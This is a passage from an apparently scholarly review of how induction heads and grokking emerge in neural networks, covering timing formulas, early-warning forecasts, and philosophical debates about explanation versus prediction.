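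Defenders could reply that the conjecture always allowed for heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Such a head might do poorly on random tokens and well on the function vector test, in which case Yin and Steinhardt would have misclassified it as a function vector head. That is possible, but Olsson and colleagues themselves defined induction heads by their behaviour on random tokens. If any head that uses earlier examples counts as an induction head, no ablation could refute the conjecture.

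### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning can also decline after it has formed. Aaditya Singh and others reported this in 2023, and Kapl and colleagues reproduced it with small networks that classify handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labeled images followed by one to classify. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could answer either from the examples in the sequence or from memory. The team tested in-context learning on new characters whose labels changed in every sequence.

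Accuracy on the new characters rose early and then gradually declined, while the networks got better at recalling the fixed labels from memory. This is almost the reverse of grokking, since a solution that works on new cases is replaced by one that works only on familiar ones. When the team changed the labels in every training sequence, so that the networks had no fixed labels to memorise, they all had close to 100 per cent accuracy after a million steps. The decline therefore seems to require a competing solution stored in the weights.

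The six arguments of 2022 don't predict this, because they concern how in-context learning arises, not whether it lasts. In ordinary language models, the token-loss difference may fade very little. In the extra runs by Şahin and colleagues, it peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600 and then settled at 0.42. It probably persists because new documents keep introducing names and phrases that no model could have memorised, so copying stays useful. Individual heads were less stable, and many in the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model reached high prefix-matching scores early and then lost them.

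According to Şahin and colleagues' summary, a 2025 follow-up by Singh's group found that competing strategies can reuse the same induction heads during training. An explanation that predicts whether in-context learning will last would therefore have to describe which other strategies the network could learn from the same data and which parts of the circuit they would share.

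## Predicting when induction heads will form

Olsson and colleagues gave no way to predict when induction heads will form. Other researchers have since studied the timing with toy models simple enough to analyse mathematically, with formulas fitted to finished training runs, and with measurements taken during a run. The toy models are the best guide to why induction heads form abruptly. Only Howe's preprint makes forecasts for individual runs.

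### Why the change is abrupt

Most of the toy models are trained on the same task. The network reads pairs of items and labels, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. If the labels are reassigned in every sequence, memorising them doesn't help, so the network has to find the earlier copy of the item and output the label that followed it, which is what an induction head does.

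In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a two-layer network with one attention head per layer on sequences of eight item-label pairs, with 32 possible labels. Accuracy rose slowly and then jumped to almost 100 per cent. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess among the labels in the sequence, which raises its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8.

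This guessing might help the induction head form, for instance by teaching the second layer to attend to labels. Reddy tested that idea by replacing the two attention layers with a model with only three adjustable numbers. These control how strongly each token attends to the one before it, how strongly the final item attends to a label whose preceding item matches it, and how strongly the final item attends to labels in general. The jump still occurred with the third number fixed at zero, so learning to attend to labels in general is not needed to trigger it.

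The two remaining numbers, together with the network's final classifier, were enough to reproduce how the training data affect the balance between in-context learning and memorising. Other researchers had reported those effects in 2022, so this is a retrodiction. Reddy attributes the abruptness to nested steps that the network has to learn in sequence. The first layer's attention feeds into the second layer's, which feeds into the classifier. In these networks, attention to the preceding token rose at the same time as accuracy, so it would have given no warning of the jump.

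*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a simpler solution may also delay the induction head. Networks were trained on random sequences built from two to eight distinct symbols. Each symbol depended on the one before, and the networks had to infer the rules from the context. They first treated all symbols as equally likely, then learned the simpler solution of predicting whichever symbols were common in the context. Finally, they formed induction heads, which based predictions on what had followed the current symbol earlier.

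### Supplying parts of the circuit in advance

Aaditya Singh's group, which had earlier reported that in-context learning can fade, intervened more directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024). They trained two-layer networks to read two labeled handwritten characters, then label a third that matched one of them. Throughout training, they fixed some of a network's internal values at what a working circuit would produce and watched how the rest of the network learned, a method they call clamping.

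| Part supplied from the start | How the training loss fell |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the preceding token | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | A plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | A short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| The first layer and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
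| The first layer and matching | A smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the first layer, the matching step and the copying step have to develop together, which makes the change abrupt. If the output depends on a product a · b · c, for example, the training signal for a is proportional to b · c, which is tiny while b and c are small. All three therefore grow slowly at first, and then each speeds up the others. If b and c already have their final values, a improves smoothly from the beginning.

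The copying step was a surprise because researchers had generally assumed it was easy to learn. Increasing the number of character classes delayed the drop by slowing the matching step, while increasing the number of labels delayed it by slowing the copying step. The team explained these delays after observing them. The same reasoning suggests that language models with larger vocabularies may form induction heads later, but the team did not test this prediction.

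They also suggest that short runs with all but one part clamped might show how a change in the data will shift the timing, because each part learns much faster alone than the whole circuit does. However, how fast a part learns alone doesn't always predict when it emerges in the full network. When they trained the network with only one second-layer head active at a time, the fastest-learning head was also the first to emerge in the full network, but the second to emerge was the third slowest when trained alone.

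### Deriving the wait from the circuit

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved how the waiting time grows in a simplified two-layer transformer. Under their assumptions, training can change only 19 independent quantities, regardless of the network's size. In experiments, three of these made up the induction head: α, which makes each label attend to the item before it; β, which matches the final item with the right label; and γ, which passes that label to the output. When the team trained only these three, the induction head formed slightly sooner than usual.

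Suppose the context contains N pairs, and a part has formed once its value reaches one half. For large N, and up to constant factors, the times are

T_γ ∝ N,  T_β ∝ N²,  T_α ∝ N²

and the parts always form in the order γ, β, α. Doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the wait for the complete circuit, and simulations agreed with this.

The order depends on the strength of each part's training signal. Untrained attention averages over the context, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what reaches the output. That is enough for γ to start learning. The signal for β is weaker by a further factor of about N, because the untrained first layer also averages. Once β and γ have formed, α gets a strong signal and grows quickly.

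This result derives the timing from the circuit, which no forecasting formula for grokking or induction heads fully does. However, the proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step uses the entire data distribution, and that the question is always about the last pair. It shows how the training time before an induction head forms grows with context length, but it doesn't predict how many steps a particular language model will need.

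### A formula based on batch size and context size

Aoyama and colleagues first posted their formula for language models in November 2025. They fitted it to 35 models, of which they had trained 29 themselves on web text, with 50 million to 350 million parameters. The other six were from the public Pythia family and had up to 6.9 billion. The formula gives the number of training tokens at which induction heads emerge:

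N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

B is the batch size (the number of texts per training step) and C is the context size (the length of each text in tokens). The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the other two factors are about 5.74 and 13.9, so N is about 46 million tokens. Pythia used B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The factors are then about 78.8 and 18.1, so the predicted N is about 820 million tokens.

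Doubling the batch size increases the number of tokens needed by about 55 per cent but reduces the number of steps by about 23 per cent, since each step covers twice as many tokens. The number of parameters had no detectable effect.

The team dated emergence by plotting the highest prefix-matching score of any head in the model over training, fitting three connected straight lines to the curve, and using the first bend as the date. The formula therefore predicts when the score begins to rise, not when the heads are fully formed. If the team instead dated emergence by the model's accuracy at continuing repeated sequences, the fitted formula would give about 151 million tokens for B = 16 and C = 1,024, more than three times the figure based on prefix matching.

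The team repeated six of their settings with three seeds each. The table compares the averages with the formula's predictions. For Pythia, the table uses Howe's measurements of the public snapshots.

| Batch size | Context size | Formula (millions of tokens) | Observed (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 16 | 21 |
| 16 | 256 | 27 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 46 | 53 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 60 | 94 |
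| 128 | 1,024 | 170 | 127 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 407 | 426 |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 | 819 | 1,070–2,100 |

In the first six settings, the formula is off by between 2 and 37 per cent, and several of these errors are too large to come from differences between seeds. For Pythia, Howe found an induction score of 0.019 at 1.07 billion tokens and 0.93 at the next snapshot, at about 2.1 billion. The rise should therefore have started between the two, and the formula puts it at least 23 per cent too early. The formula still gives a useful, though imprecise, estimate for settings that differ so widely.

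### How well the formula has been tested

The main fit used all 35 models, including the Pythia models. The only test on held-out data is a five-fold cross-validation, in which the team fitted the formula to 28 models, predicted the other seven, and repeated this until every model had been held out. Across the five groups, the formula accounted for 77 to 93 per cent of the variation in the number of steps.

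This is a fairly easy test, because many of the models share settings. All six Pythia models have the same batch and context size, so the formula gives the same prediction for all six. Unless they all fell in the same group, the formula was tested on some Pythia models after being fitted to others. The paper's correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens also makes the formula look better than it is. The number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, so B and C appear on both sides of the comparison.

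The formula comes from regression, not from the induction circuit. Aoyama and colleagues offer a plausible reason for its shape, that the model learns more from a step that covers more tokens. The formula omits the learning rate, which was the same for all 29 of their own models. Howe later found that changing the learning rate considerably alters the timing in small transformers, so the formula's constant probably would not hold for models trained at a different rate.

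The formula also seems to contradict the proof by Muşat and colleagues. Under the formula, induction heads form in fewer steps when the context is longer, but in the proof a longer context delays them. Both results can be right, because a longer context makes retrieval harder but, in ordinary text, also supplies more tokens per step and more repetitions to learn from. The toy model isolates the difficulty of retrieval. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this difficulty may start to dominate at large context sizes, where their formula would then stop working.

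They left out OLMo, another public family, because its first snapshot comes after 4 billion tokens and they thought the change had probably happened by then. Howe's measurements cast some doubt on this. A model from the first OLMo generation had an advantage on repeated text of only 0.71 nats after 8 billion tokens, and had passed Howe's threshold of 2 nats by 12 billion. But the model was already doing some copying at 8 billion, so its prefix-matching score may have started to rise much earlier. OLMo would still be a good independent test of the formula if earlier snapshots became available.

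### Controlling formation through the training text

Whether induction heads form at all depends on how repetitive the training text is. Aoyama and colleagues measure repetition by frequency, the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same text, and reliability, the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If "James" occurs again, that adds to the frequency, and if "Bond" follows it again, that adds to the reliability.

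The team trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. Heads formed when both were high enough, and the fitted boundary is

reliability = 0.156 · frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.1, the required reliability is about 0.37, and at a frequency of 0.5 it is about 0.20. Reliability matters more than frequency, so a rare but reliable pattern is more useful for forming induction heads than a common one that usually fails.

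The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In 1,024-token pieces of web text, the team measured a frequency of 0.46 and a reliability of 0.14. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.21, yet models trained on this text do form induction heads. The artificial text probably differs in an important way, because it spread repetition evenly over all tokens. In real text, names and technical terms repeat very reliably while common words do not, a difference that is lost when reliability is averaged.

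The team varied the share of natural-text passages that contained any repeated pair of tokens. At 30 per cent, no induction heads formed. Higher shares led to stronger heads and a steeper rise in the score, but did not significantly change when the rise began. Repetition therefore seems to affect whether heads form and how strong they are more than it affects when they form.

Repetition alone was not enough to produce induction heads. In text where each token was drawn independently of the one before, apart from the imposed repetitions, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, although some of these models learned to copy. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the vocabulary was divided into categories of similar words and a few words were much more common than the rest, as in human languages.

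These experiments show that researchers can control whether induction heads form, at least in small models. They can prevent them from forming by removing repetition, as Howe did in some runs. The HAPAX experiments used a milder version of this approach.

### Forecasting individual runs

Howe tried to predict differences between runs with the same settings, which the formula cannot do, using the previous-token head as an early sign. The single-author preprint dates from July 2026. Howe fixed the rules and predictions before each experiment and recorded them in the project's own public repository, not with an independent registry. That is better than having no record, but no outside body has vouched for the record.

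The main experiment trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. An alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. Induction counted as having emerged once the model had an advantage of at least 2 nats on repeated text in two consecutive tests. The alarm went off a median of 975 steps before induction emerged.

Induction heads emerged at similar times across seeds, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so someone who knew that range from earlier runs could have predicted a 1,750-step window without looking at the new run. Howe used 15 of the runs to calibrate a 300-step window, from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and induction heads emerged within it in all 15 other runs. Tracking the previous-token head therefore narrowed the window to about a sixth of its width.

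Howe then froze the rule and tested it on new settings.

| Blind test | What changed | Events inside the predicted window | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third | A new learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

These are advance predictions in the full sense, each for a single run. Howe used the account of the induction circuit to decide which component to watch, but obtained the threshold and the length of the gap from earlier runs.

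### When the alarm fails

The usual induction circuit requires a previous-token head, but a model may also develop one for other reasons. Howe exploited this weakness with a second kind of language, in which the next token depends partly on the previous one, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. In ten runs where induction could not form, the original alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400.

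The repaired rule requires a previous-token head and the first traces of copying in the model's behaviour to appear in the same test. Howe had specified this combination before the experiment. It gave no false alarms in those ten runs or in the ten runs of the original language without repetition. In the ten runs of the new language where induction did form, it correctly ranked all the formation times and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Copying alone was not reliable either, as it gave temporary false alarms in two of the ten.

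Howe reports no false alarms from the appropriate version of the rule in a total of 33 blocked runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent. The original rule had also produced no false alarms before Howe built the second language, where it failed, so the result depends heavily on which blocked runs the researcher thinks to try.

The fixed gap between alarm and event failed too. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84 per cent of the way to emergence. The revised rule is

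t_event ≈ 1.19 · t_alarm

with a window from 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm. This is the rule that passed the third blind test.

The revised rule works in more settings because it is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, which is typical of the original 30 runs, the window extends from about step 6,100 to step 7,500. That is nearly 1,400 steps, compared with 300 under the original rule, and not much narrower than the whole range over which those runs varied. The window is still informative in a new setting, where nobody knows the range beforehand. Howe has no established explanation for the 84 per cent figure, but suggests it may reflect competition between different things the network could learn.

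### Is the previous-token head always early?

The evidence seems inconsistent on when the previous-token head forms. In Howe's runs it formed well before induction, in Reddy's it appeared at the moment of the jump, and in the proof by Muşat and colleagues it always forms last. The thresholds probably explain part of the difference. Howe's alarm requires a previous-token score of only 0.10, when the head is still weak, while the proof counts a part as formed when its value reaches one half. The networks and tasks also differ, and nobody has yet measured all three with the same threshold.

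Measurements of public language models are consistent with Howe's account. In the Pythia snapshots at 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 while the induction score was near zero. Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo. In the second generation, the previous-token score was 0.22 after 1 billion tokens, and the model had no advantage on repeated text. It had gained one by the next snapshot Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens.

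These models cannot be used to test the forecasts for individual runs, because their snapshots are far apart and the Pythia models that Howe examined, which share a batch size and context size, all changed at the same snapshot. The early sign does appear in these models, however, so it is not limited to artificial languages.

In the clamping experiment by Singh and colleagues, supplying perfect attention to the preceding token left the abrupt change largely intact. The previous-token head can therefore be a good indicator of when induction will emerge without being what delays it.

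### The forecasts that failed

Howe's preprint also covers grokking, with 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. A forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay, on seeds it had not been fitted to, and a longer warning of 18,000 steps on new runs. It stopped giving useful warnings when Howe changed the training in ways that separated the weight norm from generalisation.

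This happened because the forecaster used the weight norm to avoid false alarms, and the new training methods disrupted that relationship. A simpler measure, based only on the contents of the network's internal representations, still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning but was more prone to false alarms. Adding weight-norm limits from Howe's earlier studies, instead of fitted ones, gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed conditions.

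Other attempts failed. In one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms to 5 per cent, because networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful ones did before they grokked. Thresholds fitted to arithmetic did not work on digits, and vice versa. A measure that needed no correct answers seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but a follow-up showed that it mostly detected Howe's interventions in training rather than approaching generalisation.

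Several predictions about language models were also wrong. Howe expected previous-token heads to form even in the original language without repetition, but they did not. Howe had planned to judge the forecasts by ranking alone, but the training loss did just as well on that measure, so the preprint now reports both ranking and lead time. Howe also first defined emergence as reaching half of a run's highest score, but an outlier late in one Pythia run made that definition useless.

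Reporting all of this makes the successes more credible because readers can see how many ideas Howe tried. It also shows how easily an early-warning signal can look excellent on the runs used to develop it.

### The gap to frontier models

Howe says the method is not ready for the largest models. It covers one ability, and the forecasts for individual runs come from two-layer networks trained on artificial languages with a single consumer graphics card. The most basic obstacle is that most of the abilities that worry safety researchers, unlike induction heads, have no known precursor, so someone would have to find the relevant circuit first.

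Calibration is also harder for frontier models. Howe could train dozens of copies of the same small model, including copies in which induction was impossible. A company training a frontier model usually has one run, with no comparable run in which the ability is known to be absent. Companies also change their training methods often, and any change that alters the pace of learning would require new calibration.

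Howe's most practical suggestion is that developers build a collection of deliberately blocked runs, either by removing the training data an ability depends on or by using an architecture that cannot support it. They could do this with small models before a large run begins. Removing repetition from the data is enough to block induction. It is much less clear which data to remove to block an ability such as deception or hacking, or whether a model trained without those data would still resemble the one the developer wants to monitor.

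## What an explanation is worth when it predicts nothing new

Howe knew to watch previous-token heads because Elhage and colleagues had worked out the induction circuit, though they had no forecast in mind when they did. Few accounts of grokking have guided later work in this way. Whether that makes them poor explanations depends on how explanation relates to prediction, which philosophers of science have debated since the 1940s and machine learning researchers have recently begun to debate too.

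### Explanation as prediction after the event

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and from conditions that existed before or during it. Their first example is a mercury thermometer placed in hot water, where the column drops briefly and then rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass.

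Anyone who knew all this beforehand could have deduced both the drop and the rise. Explanation and prediction therefore have the same logical form and differ only in whether the deduction comes before or after the event, which philosophers call the symmetry thesis. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served to predict the event. For instance, a burst tyre does not fully explain why a speeding car overturned, because nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst alone.

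A researcher can meet this standard with an explanation worked out years after the event, even if nobody predicted the event, provided that the same laws and conditions would have been enough to predict it beforehand.

Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition meets this standard for the network's answers but not for the timing of grokking. From the weights and the trigonometric identities, one can deduce the network's answer to a sum that nobody has tried, but not that test accuracy will jump near epoch 10,000 rather than near epoch 5,000 or 50,000. The team found no value of excluded loss at which the jump has to follow, so, as with the burst tyre, there is no law from which to deduce the timing.

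Hempel and Oppenheim thought an incomplete explanation could still be useful by showing where further research might complete it. Muşat and colleagues have done some of that research for induction heads. They derived from the circuit how the training time before the heads form grows with context length, though only in a simplified transformer.

### Explaining what nobody could have foreseen

The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the symmetry thesis in a 1959 *Science* article on evolutionary theory. He argued that biologists can explain why a species survived or died out even when the outcome depended on events nobody could have foreseen. He later described biology, in *Explanation in the Biological Sciences*, as "an increasingly typical science" rather than a backward exception.

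Scriven also used the example of paresis, a form of brain damage that only people with untreated syphilis develop. The infection seems to explain why a patient has paresis. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop it, so a doctor who knew only about the infection should have predicted that the patient would not.

Hempel answered that the infection does not explain the paresis, just as buying a ticket does not explain winning a lottery. He accepted explanations based on statistical laws, and *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) separates these inductive explanations from deductive ones. But he required the statistical law to make the event likely, and untreated syphilis does not make paresis likely.

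This is partly a dispute about the word "explain", but knowing a necessary condition is useful whether or not it counts as an explanation. Syphilis is necessary for paresis, so treating it prevents paresis. Similarly, the presence of repetition in a text doesn't let anyone predict when induction heads will form, but removing the repetition stops them from forming.

The key frequencies in modular addition fit Scriven's view quite well. Nobody could have predicted before training which five the main network would use, but Nanda and colleagues could still explain how the network uses them to add.

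However, Scriven's reason for excusing evolutionary biology does not apply to training a network. Evolution happened once, and floods and climate changes interfered with it from outside. In a training run, the starting weights, the data and the update rule alone determine the outcome, and researchers can repeat the run and record every weight at every step. If an account cannot predict when a network will grok, the account either leaves something out or requires a calculation that is too hard. In a simplified network, He, Wang and colleagues traced each neuron's final frequency to its starting weights, which shows that the key frequencies can be predicted in principle.

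### Does it matter when the evidence arrived?

One can accept that explanations need not predict and still think that a successful prediction is better evidence than a good fit to known facts. The economist John Maynard Keynes disagreed, and in his 1921 book on probability he called the special value of prediction imaginary. He argued that how well a hypothesis agrees with the evidence is a matter of logic, so it doesn't matter when someone proposed it. People who share his view often cite Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known for decades to drift in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity explained the drift in 1915, and physicists regard this as excellent evidence for the theory even though the drift was already known.

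In 2004 the philosophers Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a qualified defence of successful prediction as evidence that a theory is not overfitted. A curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every data point, including those that are off because of measurement error, and it will then predict new points badly. A theorist who has seen all the data may likewise have fitted a theory to accidents in the data without anyone noticing, which could not have happened if the theorist predicted the data before seeing them. The prediction adds much less if we can inspect the theory and see that it had little room for adjustment.

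Machine learning researchers apply the same reasoning when they measure a network's accuracy on a test set. They have been less strict about their explanations. For instance, Furuta and colleagues' frequency measure closely matches test accuracy, but the match is weak evidence until someone tries their tuned cut-off on new operations.

The best example for Keynes's side in this subject is the order in which networks prefer the representations of a group. Wu and colleagues recovered the published order by counting the fewest points that each representation needs. The count has no adjustable parameters, so it would hardly be more convincing if they had made it a year before the frequencies came out. They did choose what to count, which leaves a little room for overfitting, but far less than a tuned threshold does.

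The date of a prediction matters because it limits how much a researcher could have adjusted the analysis to fit the result. Interpretability researchers can adjust a great deal, since they choose the components, the thresholds, the type of ablation and the runs to report. Advance prediction is therefore worth more in this field than in one where a theory yields a single number. For example, Howe's first alarm for induction heads looked faultless until Howe tried it on a second artificial language.

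### How a mechanism could work and how it does

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which describe parts and activities that could produce a phenomenon, from how-actually explanations, which describe the ones that do. A how-possibly explanation can fit everything known about the phenomenon and still be wrong.

Varma and colleagues' simulation with two lookup tables is a how-possibly explanation of grokking. It reproduces the familiar curves, but no transformer contains those tables. The proof that ridge regression groks is also only a how-possibly explanation of grokking in transformers. The efficiency account came closer to a how-actually explanation when the team measured parameter norms in trained transformers, and again when ungrokking occurred as they had predicted.

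It is easy to mistake one kind for the other, as the clock formula's fairly good fit to a pizza network showed.

Researchers usually get from a how-possibly explanation to a how-actually one by intervening. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) set out the idea of causation behind this method, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y, or its probability, while everything else stays fixed. A mechanistic explanation therefore shows where one could intervene to change the outcome, whereas a law that merely covers the case may not.

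Millière and Buckner also explain why perfect prediction is not sufficient. One could write out a language model as a single enormous function and calculate every output from it without explaining why the model behaves as it does in a particular situation. Similarly, one could determine when a network will grok by carrying out every update, but that is just training the network, so it gives the answer only once the network has grokked.

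An explanation that forecasts nothing about future training runs can still predict what would happen if the network were altered, and an intervention could prove it wrong. If a circuit works as described, removing one part should ruin the network's answers and removing another should not. Nanda and colleagues' account passed this test, which it could have failed.

But removing parts of a finished network only tests how that network works. To test why an ability appeared when it did, researchers have to intervene during training. Truong and colleagues did this by holding the weight norm fixed, and the smeared-key and HAPAX models are other examples. Each of these experiments provided evidence about a cause, though none forecast when an ability would appear.

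An intervention can also succeed without showing which mechanism is responsible. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value improved Stander and colleagues' networks, as their coset account predicted, but it also improved a network that has no cosets to use.

### Many circuits for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made it clearer how common this is by counting every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, they trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then applied the two usual strategies of mechanistic interpretability.

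The first approach is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Researchers testing it tried every possible subset of neurons and connections and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these circuits, they looked for every reading consistent with the neurons' activity in which each neuron acts as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found an average of about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

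In the second strategy, the researcher starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The team took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searched for neurons whose activity could represent the intermediate steps. They tested each match by changing an intermediate step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the neurons, and checking whether both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

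As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

These totals overstate the number of distinct explanations because they count the same algorithm separately when it appears in different neurons. The test for circuits is also lenient, since it checks only whether a part of the network can do the job alone, not whether the network fails without it. An explanation that passes both tests, as Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition did, has far fewer rivals, though it may still have some.

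Researchers disagree about whether a model has a single correct explanation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that it does. They consider a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. This standard is much stricter than Méloux and colleagues' tests, and it would exclude many of their circuits.

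Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that no single way of dividing a network into parts is the correct one, just as no single level of study in biology, whether cells, organs or whole animals, is the correct one. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that several explanations are acceptable as long as people can use each one to predict and control the network.

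Having several explanations does little harm when they describe different levels, or when they agree on every case that will come up. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so the rival circuits have few cases on which to differ. It becomes a problem when people rely on an explanation for inputs or changes that nobody has tested, because explanations that agreed until then may diverge. The representation and coset readings of group networks both seemed adequate until Wu and colleagues tried to use each to prove something about accuracy and got no useful result from either.

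### A complaint about narrow explanations

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) questions the usefulness of work on grokking more than its truth. The paper discusses "edge cases", surprising effects that rarely appear in practical applications. It argues that because an edge case causes no practical trouble, explaining it may be worth no more than solving a puzzle. The work becomes valuable when it refines a broad theory of how networks learn.

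Jeffares and van der Schaar use a parody to argue that one cannot judge an explanation by how well it describes the data behind it, which is close to Hitchcock and Sober's point about overfitting. They counted how many of a network's weights round to a prime number and showed that the count, averaged over ten seeds, rises along with test accuracy during grokking. The measure does not use the test labels. The count rises because most weights start close to zero, and neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so weights round to primes only as they grow.

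But we can reject the prime-number theory without appealing to usefulness. Multiplying the final layer's weights by a positive constant changes how many of them round to primes, but it doesn't change any of the model's answers, because it scales all the logits equally. The theory therefore fails the kind of test that the Fourier account passed. The parody is a good objection to measures that only track the test accuracy curve, but a much weaker one to accounts that interventions have supported.

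Their evidence that grokking is an edge case is fairly strong:

- Researchers see it mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and it weakens as the datasets grow.
- Attempts to observe ordinary grokking in realistic settings had failed.
- On other kinds of data, such as images, researchers have had to start with greatly inflated weights.
- Some of the drama comes from plotting accuracy, since curves of the loss often look less remarkable.

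The last point doesn't always hold, since the test loss also fell suddenly in Nanda and colleagues' main run. Otherwise the later work mostly agrees with them. Even the grokking experiments with two-step questions used invented facts.

Jeffares and van der Schaar do not want researchers to abandon grokking. They credit it with prompting better measures of progress during training, and with leading Prieto and colleagues to the rounding errors in the softmax. Small experiments also suit researchers without much computing power. Their proposals are mainly about how to do the work:

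- share code that reproduces each effect, and record the conditions under which it occurs
- compare competing explanations directly
- prefer theories that make predictions beyond the setting in which someone developed them
- publish negative results and replications
- preregister studies, which means recording the hypothesis and the planned analysis before seeing the data

Preregistration addresses overfitting because it lets readers see how much researchers adjusted their explanation after seeing the results. Among studies of induction heads and grokking, Howe's dated predictions and published failures come closest to preregistration. Varma and colleagues could have preregistered their prediction of ungrokking with almost no extra effort.

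The advice to favour broadly useful theories is harder to follow. Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful, and reply that a noisy estimate is better than a random one. That is fair, but Prieto and colleagues made their discovery by asking why some networks fail to grok without weight decay, which looks like a narrow question. A reviewer who applied the advice strictly might well have rejected the project.

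The complaint also applies only to grokking, since induction heads form in ordinary language models, including large ones. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that even a narrow explanation of an effect may be valuable when the effect is common in practice.

### Biology and physics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) set a different standard in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They want a "learning mechanics" that starts from the basic equations of training and makes quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. As one example of progress, they cite a rule for how the learning rate should change as a network gets wider, which lets engineers find a good learning rate on a small model and adjust it for a large one. Among the unsolved problems, they list calculating in advance how fast loss falls as models and datasets grow, which researchers can so far only measure.

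Simon and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics as its physics. In their view, interpretability is still largely qualitative and depends heavily on human judgement. That is fair for the field as a whole, but the modular-addition circuit is an exception because it yields an accurate formula for the logits. However, the formula describes a trained network, and they want a theory of the training process.

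No account of the timing of induction heads yet fully meets their standard. Muşat and colleagues derived their law from the circuit, but only for a simplified model. Aoyama and colleagues found their formula for real models by curve fitting. Simon and colleagues would not dismiss the formula for that, because they count simple empirical laws among the foundations of the coming theory. They compare such laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which described the orbits long before Newton explained them.

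They also expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or artificial cases, and accept this for the sake of a simple account of realistic networks. Grokking on modular arithmetic could easily be one of those cases. A successful general theory might therefore leave it unexplained, and explaining it would still require the circuit-level accounts.

The comparison with biology does not settle how much interpretability should predict, either. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what evolution did for biology, by showing how the mechanisms came to exist. But evolution is Scriven's example of a theory that explains without predicting.

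### What post hoc accounts have contributed

Even if Scriven is wrong, explanations that come after the event can correct false beliefs. The rise in excluded loss showed that the generalising circuit was already forming during the long wait before grokking, when it would be natural to think the network had stopped learning. Nobody can use this to predict when the next jump will happen, but it shows that a flat curve is poor evidence that no new ability is forming.

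Post hoc accounts also help later researchers choose what to measure. Simon and colleagues list induction heads and the Fourier features of arithmetic networks among the discoveries that prompted new mathematical theory, including Reddy's model of abrupt learning. Howe's forecasts depend on the previous-token head, and Truong and colleagues' formula for the delay depends on the weight norm, which Liu and colleagues had already singled out. The earlier accounts identified these quantities, but both teams had to obtain the thresholds from completed runs.

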